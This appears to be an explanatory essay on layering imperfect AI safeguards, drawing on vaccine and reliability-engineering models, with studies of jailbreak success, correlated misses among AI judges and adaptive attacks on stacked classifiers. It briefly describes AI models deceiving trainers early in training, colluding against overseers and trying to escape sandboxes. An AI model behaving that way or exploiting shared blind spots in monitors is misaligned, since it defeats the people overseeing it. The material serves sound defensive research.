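# Designing AI risk mitigations that are only partly effective

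## What does it mean for an AI safeguard to be partly effective?

A safeguard is any measure meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Companies that build general-purpose AI, which can write text, code and plans on almost any subject, use safeguards against people who want help with a crime or a weapon. They also use safeguards against the systems' own mistakes, which matter more now that AI agents carry out tasks on computers without a person approving each step.

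No known safeguard works every time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from giving users instructions for committing crimes. Anyone responsible for such a system therefore has to work with measures that stop some failures and attacks but miss others. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from medicine and industrial safety, which faced it long before AI did.

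### Efficacy

Vaccine researchers express partial protection as a ratio, and the ratio works equally well for AI:

efficacy = 1 − (harm with the safeguard ÷ harm without it)

In a vaccine trial, "harm" is the share of people in each group who catch the disease (Edlefsen, 2014, *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*). Suppose a chatbot with no safeguards would contribute to 200 successful frauds a year, and a filter reduces that number to 50. The filter's efficacy is 1 − 50/200, or 75%. An efficacy of zero means the safeguard has no effect on harm, and a negative efficacy means it increases harm.

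The term "harm without it" is hard to measure. Vaccine researchers can measure it in a placebo group, but a developer who gives every user the same filter has no comparison group and must estimate how much harm would have occurred without the filter.

A filter's efficacy can also be lower than the share of requests it blocks, because some people it turns away may find help elsewhere. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of requests for help with fraud, so its miss rate (the share of harmful attempts it fails to stop) is 10%. If half the people it turns away find equally good help elsewhere, frauds fall from 200 to 110, and the efficacy is 45%.

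### The main safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry association's account of what its member companies do, covers most of the measures that recur in this field.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, usually through examples and human ratings of its answers. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it.

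Monitoring means watching how people use a system over time, so the developer can suspend an account whose requests look harmless individually but alarming together. Access limits restrict who may use a model or its riskier functions, for instance through identity checks or release to a small group first. A sandbox is a closed computing environment where an AI agent can work without reaching the internet or changing files outside it, which is little help when the agent's job is to act on the outside world. Incident response limits the damage after something goes wrong, for example by shutting a system down or repairing what it broke.

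### Ways of being partial

Two safeguards with the same efficacy can fall short in quite different ways, and the number does not show which.

The most obvious way for a safeguard to be partly effective is to miss a fraction of all attempts at misuse, more or less at random. Refusal training often behaves like this, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Other safeguards stop some people completely but barely hinder others. For example, Bengio and colleagues judge that many casual users face a significant barrier when a hosting site removes a freely downloadable model that someone has altered for harmful use. A motivated person can still get a copy that somebody else saved.

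A safeguard can also work better in some cases than in others. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that filtering training data works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Protection can also vary by language without anyone intending it. According to some researchers, a chatbot is likelier to do something harmful when its training data contained little of the language in use, as is the case for many languages of the Global South.

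Some safeguards only delay misuse. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training, but according to the 2025 update, a small amount of further training can bring it back. Unlearning therefore only delays the misuse of a model that anyone can download and modify, and how useful that delay is depends on whether anyone uses it to prepare.

A safeguard may also make each incident less severe without reducing the number of incidents, as a sandbox does when an agent misbehaves inside it. Its efficacy then depends on whether one measures incidents or damage. If each incident does a tenth of the damage it did before, efficacy is zero by number of incidents and 90% by damage.

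Finally, protection wears off. *The Interaction between Seasonality and Pulsed Interventions against Malaria in Their Effects on the Reproduction Number* models a vaccine whose efficacy decays with a fixed half-life between campaigns. With starting efficacy e₀, a time T between campaigns and a half-life d, the average over the cycle is

e₀ × (1 − exp(−δ)) ÷ δ, where δ = T × ln 2 ÷ d

If the campaigns come exactly one half-life apart, a vaccine that starts at 90% efficacy averages about 65%. The same calculation would apply to a classifier that its developer retrains each time its efficacy halves, if the decline were smooth. It often won't be, because attackers keep devising new jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards), and efficacy can drop in a day once one circulates.

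### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

A safeguard can miss some attempts or miss some people, and vaccine researchers have a term for each. A "leaky" vaccine lowers everyone's risk at each exposure by the same proportion. An "all-or-nothing" vaccine protects some people completely and does nothing for the rest. Lee, Nande and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* that "90% efficacy" could describe either, and that researchers typically cannot tell which, because they would have to observe people with repeated, known exposures for a long time.

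The difference between a leaky safeguard and an all-or-nothing one doesn't affect the expected number of successful attacks if each attacker tries only once. With repeated attempts the effect can be very large, and people who attack AI systems can usually try again. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, each of whom would succeed on the first attempt without a safeguard. A leaky safeguard stops each attempt with 90% probability, independently of earlier attempts. An all-or-nothing safeguard always stops 900 of the attackers and never stops the other 100.

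| Attempts per attacker | Attackers who succeed, leaky | Attackers who succeed, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 410 | 100 |
| 10 | 651 | 100 |
| 20 | 878 | 100 |
| 50 | 995 | 100 |

The leaky column is 1,000 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) for n attempts. Efficacy falls from 90% to 35% after ten attempts and is close to zero after fifty. Edlefsen gives a more extreme example from medicine. A vaccine that halves the risk at each exposure protects about half of the people exposed once, but about 0.2% of those exposed nine times.

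The people who get past a partly effective safeguard are therefore disproportionately the persistent ones. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 attackers try once and 50 try twenty times. About 139 succeed, so overall efficacy is 86%. But the persistent 5% account for nearly a third of the successes, and the safeguard's efficacy against them is only 12%. If persistent attackers also tend to have more serious intent, the overall figure mostly reflects how well the safeguard stops the less serious ones.

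Something like this may happen with real vaccines. The efficacy of one malaria vaccine ranged from 17% in Burkina Faso to 66% in Kilifi, Kenya, and *Limited available evidence supports theoretical predictions of reduced vaccine efficacy at higher exposure dose* cites differences in exposure among individuals as a likely contributor to such gaps between trials. A safeguard's efficacy in one population of users may be just as poor a guide to its efficacy in another.

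Lee and colleagues simulated how the two kinds of failure affect an epidemic. In one simulation, the disease infects 90% of the population if nobody is vaccinated. Vaccinating half the population beforehand with a 60% effective vaccine reduces this to 63% if the vaccine is leaky and 50% if it is all-or-nothing. The all-or-nothing vaccine was never worse in any condition they tried. The difference was largest when a moderately effective vaccine was given early, to many people, against a fast-spreading disease.

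That last result needs a caveat when applied to AI. In the epidemic model, the all-or-nothing vaccine fails people at random, but whether an AI safeguard fails probably depends on the attacker's skill and resources. An identity check that stops every amateur but no professional criminal is all-or-nothing protection. If professionals do most of the damage, it may prevent less harm than a leaky filter that hinders everyone somewhat.

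Most safeguards lie between the extremes. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* describes the whole range with a distribution, g(x), the proportion of people for whom a vaccine has individual efficacy x. A leaky vaccine has the same efficacy for everyone. An all-or-nothing vaccine has an efficacy of 1 for some people and 0 for the rest. A "leaky-or-nothing" vaccine gives some people partial protection and the rest none, much like a classifier that works tolerably in English but fails in a language it hardly saw in training.

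Real attackers also violate the table's assumption that attempts are independent. Some learn from each refusal, so their tenth try is better than their first, and the table overstates the leaky safeguard's effectiveness against them. Others repeat the same failing request, in which case the table understates its effectiveness. A developer can also limit the number of attempts. If monitoring closes an account after three blocked requests, a leaky 90% safeguard lets through 27% of attackers instead of the 65% who would get through in ten tries, at least until they open new accounts.

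### The Swiss cheese model

Since each safeguard has gaps, developers usually use several. Each safeguard that an attack or failure must get past before it causes harm is called a layer. Using several layers so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm is called defence in depth. The standard illustration is psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, describe how the model grew out of the 1980s debates on human error and industrial accidents and developed over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall.

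In Reason's Swiss cheese model, slices of cheese stand in a row between a hazard and its potential victim. Each slice is a barrier, and each hole is a weakness in it. The holes open and close, and an accident happens when holes in every slice briefly line up. Reason argued that the last person's mistake is seldom the whole explanation for an accident, since the other barriers must have failed too.

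The Swiss cheese model is a good picture, but people who use it disagree about what it means. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) surveyed 85 health-care quality and safety professionals who said they knew the model well. They interpreted its parts correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. Most (89%) recognised that plugging a hole makes the system safer, but only 32% said the same of adding a slice. Only 16.5% recognised that a procedure that limits the harm from an error is also a slice. The respondents were volunteers, the questionnaire was untested, and the "correct" answers were Perneger's own reading of the model. Even so, if specialists overlook slices that limit damage, AI developers may overlook them too.

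For AI, the model's largest omission is the attacker. Perneger observes that the model directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That suits a hospital, where giving a patient the wrong drug is an accident. A person who wants to misuse an AI system searches for the holes, remembers where they are and may tell others. The 2025 update cites research in which even several layers of safeguards were vulnerable to attacks designed to break them one at a time.

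A single cause can also open holes in several slices, even though the slices look separate. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, gives the example of a technician who mislabels an X-ray and a surgeon who does not notice, both because they are in a hurry. When several layers fail for one shared reason, it is called a common-cause failure, and it makes the holes line up more often than they would if the layers failed independently. A classifier and the model it guards could share a weakness if both were trained on similar data.

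The best-known drawing of the Swiss cheese model, which Reason published in 2000, also leaves out the causes of the holes. Perneger notes that versions from 1995 and 1997 had included them, showing the chains of events and workplace conditions behind each weakness. The 2000 drawing also doesn't give the sizes of the holes, so a slice that is nearly all hole makes the defences look as thick as a sound slice does.

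### How widely developers use layers, and what is known of their effect

Even so, layering safeguards has become ordinary practice. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues found that developers were adopting defence in depth, which they illustrated with a Swiss cheese diagram of four layers: training, deployment, post-deployment monitoring and societal resilience. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all applied stronger protections to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks describing how they would test and control their most capable systems, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

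By the time the 2026 edition was published in February, developers were increasingly deploying safety-trained models with input and output filters and additional monitors. The edition defines defence in depth as layers of *independent* safeguards and compares it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. It makes weaker claims about how well layering works against systemic risks, such as labour market disruption, than against accidents and misuse.

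It is far less clear how much harm all this prevents. The closest thing to a measurement is the success rate of prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written input to get round a model's safeguards. In results that developers themselves reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, this rate fell slightly, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

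An attack success rate of 50% after ten tries could reflect either leaky or all-or-nothing protection. If the protection is leaky, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the safeguards stop about 93% of single attempts. If it is all-or-nothing, half of the attacks work every time and the other half never work. Limiting the number of attempts would help a great deal in the first case but hardly at all in the second. The figure also predates the models of 2026.

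In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but they also find that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Both findings can be true because they concern different people. Most users who might cause harm make no special effort to get past a filter, and the attacks designed to defeat it come from the few who do. A single efficacy figure for the filter averages over both groups in proportions that nobody outside the company knows.

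Safeguards are difficult to assess partly because developers change their models and attackers change their methods faster than researchers can run realistic tests. Companies also differ widely in how much they disclose. The 2025 update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risk, which found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

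## How much protection do several imperfect safeguards give together?

The joint miss rate, the share of harmful attempts that get past every layer, measures how much protection stacked safeguards give together. Calculating it requires knowing how often each layer misses and how often the layers miss the same attempts. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this overlap for AI safeguards.

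### The product rule

An attempt gets past two layers if the first layer misses it and the second then misses it too:

joint miss rate = P(first layer misses) × P(second layer misses, given that the first did)

This holds for any two layers. They are independent if the second layer's chance of missing an attempt is the same whether or not the first one missed it. In that case the last term is simply the second layer's own miss rate, and repeating the step for each further layer gives the product rule:

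joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of problems together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. So three mediocre safeguards can protect as well as one excellent safeguard that nobody may know how to build. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times, but if they always fail at the same time, they fail together 10% of the time and nine of the ten add no protection.

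If layers fail independently, their joint miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. The actual rate can be higher, up to the miss rate of the best single layer, which it reaches when every attempt that layer misses also gets past the others. It can also be lower, even zero, as when three layers each miss 10% of attempts but no attempt is missed by more than one layer.

For two layers, one formula covers the whole range. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write it with the correlation ρ between the layers' misses:

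joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If two layers each miss 10%, their joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times ρ, the correlation between their misses. The 1% expected from independent layers is so small that even a correlation of 0.1, which most researchers would call weak, nearly doubles the joint miss rate to 1.9%. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

### Shared causes

Reliability engineers have a simple way of allowing for common-cause failure, called the beta-factor model. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, defines it. In the simplest version, that cause defeats every layer at once, and each layer's remaining failures are independent. If each layer has a miss rate of m, then to a close approximation

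joint miss rate = βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ

Suppose again that three layers each miss 10% of attempts, but a tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause. That cause lets 1% of attempts through all the layers, no matter how many there are. The remaining 9% miss rates multiply as before, giving 0.09³, or about 0.07%. The joint miss rate is therefore about 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% given by the product rule.

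A fourth layer lowers the joint miss rate only to 1.01%, and adding more layers can't bring it below 1%. Halving β lowers the joint miss rate of the original three layers to 0.59%. A developer who already has three layers should probably spend the next month looking for causes of failure that the layers share.

Safeguards in an AI system can fail together for mundane reasons. If a company trains all its classifiers on one written policy about dangerous content, a kind of harm the policy overlooks may get past all of them. Someone with a single stolen administrator password might switch off several layers, and so might a software update.

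*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, likewise argues that when two protective barriers each rarely fail by themselves, even a comparatively small shared cause can account for most of their joint failures. The paper also warns that a barrier can be fully independent of the others and still fail too often, or act too late, to be much use.

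The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, when a real one might defeat only two out of five. β is also hard to estimate. Safety engineers often use a structured checklist, and AI safeguards don't have a long record of failures to estimate it from.

### Attempts of unequal difficulty

Layers can also fail together when they share no parts and nothing has broken, simply because some attempts are harder to catch than others.

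Imagine that 90% of harmful attempts are easy to catch and 10% are hard. Each layer misses 1% of the easy ones and 91% of the hard ones, so its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91, which is again 10%. Within each group, the layers miss independently. All three layers together then miss

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.91³ ≈ 7.5%

That is 75 times the figure from the product rule, and barely better than one layer alone. Almost every attempt that gets past the first layer is a hard one, so the second layer, which misses only 10% of all attempts, misses 83% of these.

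| Layers, each missing 10% | Joint miss rate if independent | If a tenth of misses share a cause | If attempts differ in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 8.29% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 7.54% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 6.86% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 3.89% |

The last column does keep falling, but very slowly. It would take 49 layers to reach the 0.1% that three independent layers achieve.

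When the same attempts are hard for both layers, their joint miss rate is m² plus the variance of the miss rate across attempts, which in this example is 1% + 7.29% = 8.29%. The variance is zero only if every attempt is equally hard, which is almost never true. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty alone are enough to make independently developed components fail together.

This result depends on the same attempts being hard for both layers. If a different tenth of attempts is hard for the second layer, and it catches 99% of those that are hard for the first, the two layers together miss about 0.19% of attempts, compared with 1% under the product rule. A developer choosing a second layer may therefore do better with one that has different weaknesses from the first than with a more accurate one that shares them.

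Testing the layers separately would not reveal these differences, because each layer has a 10% miss rate in every column of the table. To tell the columns apart, testers have to run all the layers on the same attempts and count how many get through.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voting system takes the majority answer. Its advocates expected it to be very reliable because they assumed that people who worked separately would make different mistakes.

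In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification, and the experimenters told them not to discuss the project with one another. A program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. The experimenters then ran each program on a million more random tests and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

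Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. The gap was proportionally much wider for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 tests, when fewer than one such test would be expected, and eight failed together on two tests.

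About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and many of these shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't safe when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

Similar training doesn't seem to explain this, at least at the level of the university, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both campuses. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others. On a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, as one would expect if they made the same mistakes because some parts were harder than others.

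Knight and Leveson had tested one small application, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, so they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption implies. Some of the method's proponents still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

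Even if some other set of programs did fail independently, it may be impossible to confirm this for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. If multiplying the programs' failure rates gives one joint failure in ten billion attempts, nobody can run enough attempts to check. Butler and Finelli also consider the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it without tests.

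The question is topical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. Whether the versions will contain different mistakes depends on how much the models' errors differ.

### Correlated errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in three large sets of answers. In one, 349 models each answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and in another, 71 models each answered 14,042. In the third, 20 models rated how well job applicants suited vacancies, across 1,800 pairings.

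On the 71-model set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the 349-model set, where questions usually had more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models' mistakes were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

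That last result complicates plans to layer the best available models. As models improve, each layer may miss less, but a larger share of what it misses may also get past the other layers. The stack would then improve by less than separate tests of each layer suggest.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they are not joint miss rates. The comparison with random choice probably also exaggerates the effect, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two classifiers used as safeguards both pass a dangerous request, it hardly matters whether they do so for the same reason.

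The hiring part of the study is more directly relevant. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but in the simulation around 20% got none. Being rejected by all 20 firms is much like an attempt being missed by 20 layers of safeguards, and here the product rule underestimates how often that happens by a factor of more than 60. Some of those applicants must have been poorly suited to the job, so the models' agreement often reflected real differences between applicants, but the product rule fails whatever the reason for the agreement.

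Kim and colleagues also had models grade the answers of other models. The graders scored models less accurate than themselves too highly, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. In some cases the effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company. A developer who uses one language model to monitor another should expect the monitor to be worst at detecting the errors it would have made.

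### Measurements of joint failure in 2026

Two studies from 2026 measured joint failure among actual AI safeguards.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they happen. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The others were AI judges, language models that read the proposed action and give a verdict. Yang tested them all on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

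| Pair of layers | Misses alone | Joint misses, product rule | Joint misses, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges from one company | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The product rule worked well for the rules and the judge, but was wrong by a factor of nearly five for the two judges. Using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang added a judge from a third company, the new judge's misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as those overlapped with one another.

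Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers, which is the number of independent layers of the same average quality that would give that rate. Four AI judges were equivalent to about 1.65 layers, counting an action passed to a human as a miss. The rules plus a single judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09. On the same scale, the three layers in the shared-cause example above are equivalent to 1.97 layers, and the three in the unequal-difficulty example are equivalent to 1.12.

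Improving one layer did not necessarily improve the stack. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but a stack of three judges plus the rules missed as many actions as before, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught. Someone who tested only the rule layer would have seen the improvement without learning that it added no protection to the stack.

A list of rules may not complement every AI judge. The rules missed 53% of a group of actions from cloud computing, an area they did not cover. When Yang tested the layers on 558 risky scripts from another research team, every layer missed most of them, and the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang notes that finding no correlation between rules and judges does not show that they are independent, because the sample was too small to settle this for most pairs. The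 tests also included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and a person who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them applies.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a similar result for AI judges more generally. Nine judges from seven model families together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

The other study did include an adaptive attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an older, weakly protected open model and ran an automated attack on 100 harmful requests, adjusting the attack to each safeguard. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. A single classifier cut this to 3%, and all seven safeguards together cut it to 2%, but the difference between 3% and 2% could be due to chance.

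The comparison is more informative without that classifier. The best of the other six safeguards, tested alone, let through 65% of attacks. In separate tests, all six failed on the same 47% of requests, so one would predict that together they let through 47%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six as one system, 57% of attacks got through. Combining the safeguards therefore gave less than half of the expected improvement over the best one alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone.

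Most of the overlap arose because some requests were easier than others to get the model to answer, whichever safeguard was in place. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation between the six safeguards. In Yang's data, difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures among AI judges, depending on how one measures it, so the effect in the unequal-difficulty example evidently occurs in practice too. Neither study could establish what causes the rest.

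The specific rates in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study probably don't carry over to current products, which have stronger models and better classifiers. Several of the six safeguards also did almost nothing under this attack, and two safeguards that let everything through will agree with each other. Still, Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that in every case where the data were good enough to show an error, the assembled system was weaker than its separately tested parts implied.

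Stacking safeguards also blocks more harmless requests, because a stack usually blocks a request if any layer flags it. If each of n independent layers wrongly blocks a share f of harmless requests, the stack blocks 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of them. Three layers that each block 5% would together block about 14%. Overlap helps here, since layers that flag the same harmless requests inconvenience fewer people.

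In practice that advantage can disappear. When Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards were tested separately on 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard. When combined, the safeguards refused 83, including 23 that none of them had refused alone. Some of the safeguards changed the model's instructions or its input, and these changes interacted.

### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

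The measurements so far concern layers that inspect requests or actions. Developers also rely on alignment techniques, which are meant to give a model acceptable aims and behaviour. Researchers can't reliably measure how often these techniques would fail together in a much more capable system, because nobody has such a system to test. Dung and Mai instead compared seven techniques by reasoning about which conditions might make each one fail.

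Three of the techniques require fairly few resources to use with today's models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. A variant of this method has an AI system give the ratings, guided by written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn the intended behaviour rather than copy the supervisor's mistakes.

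The remaining four are less established as ways of aligning advanced systems. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human picks the winner. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alter them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and the combined result is used to train a stronger one.

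Dung and Mai checked each technique against seven failure modes, which they define as conditions under which there is a non-negligible chance that it fails to provide safety:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or in lost performance.
- **Capability jump:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden leaps.
- **Early deception:** a model starts pretending to share its developers' goals early in training.
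- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly across the board.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

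In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai judge the technique vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
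| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three cheap techniques share five failure modes, and two of the techniques share a sixth. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to how developers build current models. All three techniques adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities from a huge body of text, and all three depend on someone being able to tell good work from bad. If a model learned to deceive early on, for instance, it could give the desired answers to both human and AI raters, so using both kinds of rater would add little protection.

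Scientist AI and iterated amplification are the techniques with the fewest failure modes, but both are expensive, and a company racing its competitors has good reason to avoid them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try them. They are also interested in combining debate with representation engineering, because the only definite failure mode the two share is bad generalisation. It is not yet known whether debate works in practice, or whether the two would work together.

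The table presents the resource-intensive techniques somewhat more favorably than Dung and Mai's discussion does. In the text, they say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and they conclude that very high capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI. Adding these weaknesses to the table makes the two techniques look less exceptional, but the overlap among the three less resource-intensive techniques remains.

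Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. It covers a sample of techniques and failure modes, and they expect later evidence to change the table's entries. The entries are theoretical judgements, not measured failure rates, so nobody can use them to calculate a joint miss rate. A "yes" might represent a 2% or a 90% chance of failure under that condition, and some of the conditions may never arise.

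The entries also mix different kinds of failure. Human feedback gets a "yes" for emergent misalignment because it doesn't prevent the problem, whereas early deception could corrupt the feedback process itself. The second kind seems more worrying when estimating overlap, because the same deceptive behaviour would work against several techniques at once.

Failures of this sort also differ from the misses in the earlier examples, where a joint miss rate of 7.5% meant that about 75 of every 1,000 harmful attempts got through. A model either has learned to deceive its trainers or it hasn't. If it has, every technique that depends on its honesty during training may fail for as long as the model is in use. A 7.5% chance of such deception could therefore mean a 92.5% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 7.5% chance that none of the layers works.

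Dung and Mai compared only techniques that act on the model itself. They left out monitoring, testing and outside controls, which they regard as promising additions because these work so differently. Human feedback and a sandbox, for example, may overlap much less than the table suggests, provided the sandbox can still contain a model that is trying to get out.

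## When is one strong barrier better than several weak ones?

When layers miss the same attempts, they protect less together than their separate miss rates suggest. A developer might therefore reasonably stop adding layers and spend the money on making one very strong. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this is wise, partly because they have different threats in mind.

### Why many people favour layers

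No safeguard is known to be good enough on its own. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that no single brilliant insight will solve AI safety, and that developers will need defence in depth and a lot of safety infrastructure before and after they release a system.

A safeguard that looks good enough may still contain an unnoticed error that makes it worthless. Suppose a company can afford either one barrier that it believes misses 0.1% of harmful attempts, or three independent layers that it believes miss 10% each. If those estimates are right, both options miss 0.1%. But if any safeguard, strong or weak, has a 5% chance of containing such an error, the strong barrier's expected miss rate is about 5.1%, nearly all of which comes from the chance that it doesn't work at all. Each weak layer's expected miss rate is 14.5%, so the three together are expected to miss 0.145³, or about 0.3%.

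The layers lose this advantage if one error would make all three worthless, since their expected miss rate is then also about 5.1%. If the errors are separate, even a company that already has the strong barrier can cut its expected miss rate from 5.1% to 0.7% by adding one of the 10% layers.

Weak layers can also provide delay and warning. According to *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by expert advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a severe reactor accident usually takes substantial time to reach the point where nobody can prevent damage to the core. Trained staff can use that time to intervene. Similarly, an identity check may delay a determined criminal by a week and leave a record for investigators, even if the criminal eventually gets past it.

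One project can make good use of only so much money and talent. A company's best cybersecurity engineers may be little help in training a model to refuse requests, and the hundredth person to join the refusal team will probably achieve less than the tenth.

### Dividing a budget

How much this last point matters depends on what each additional unit of spending buys. In the simplest case, a layer with no funding misses everything, and each unit of spending halves its miss rate. If a developer spends b₁ units on one layer and b₂ on another, and the layers are independent, then

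joint miss rate = 2^(−b₁) × 2^(−b₂) = 2^(−(b₁ + b₂))

The joint miss rate depends only on the total budget, not on how it is divided among layers. Six units halve the rate six times, to 1.6%, whether they all go to one layer or to six different ones.

With diminishing returns, each further unit spent on the same layer achieves less. For example, the first unit might halve the miss rate, the second cut the remainder by a third, and the third cut it by a quarter, so that b units give a miss rate of 1 ÷ (1 + b). A layer might instead be useless below a threshold. Suppose the first two units achieve nothing, and each later unit halves the miss rate. The table shows what six units achieve in each case.

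| How the six units are split | Constant proportional returns | Diminishing returns | Threshold of two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of six | 1.6% | 14.3% | 6.3% |
| Two layers of three | 1.6% | 6.3% | 25% |
| Three layers of two | 1.6% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Six layers of one | 1.6% | 1.6% | 100% |

Splitting the budget across several barriers makes sense when spending on each has diminishing returns, but there is a stronger case for concentrating it on one when a barrier does little until spending reaches a threshold. Such thresholds are common in security. Locking nine of a building's ten doors does little to stop a burglar who tries every door, and a sandbox with one open route to the internet has much the same problem.

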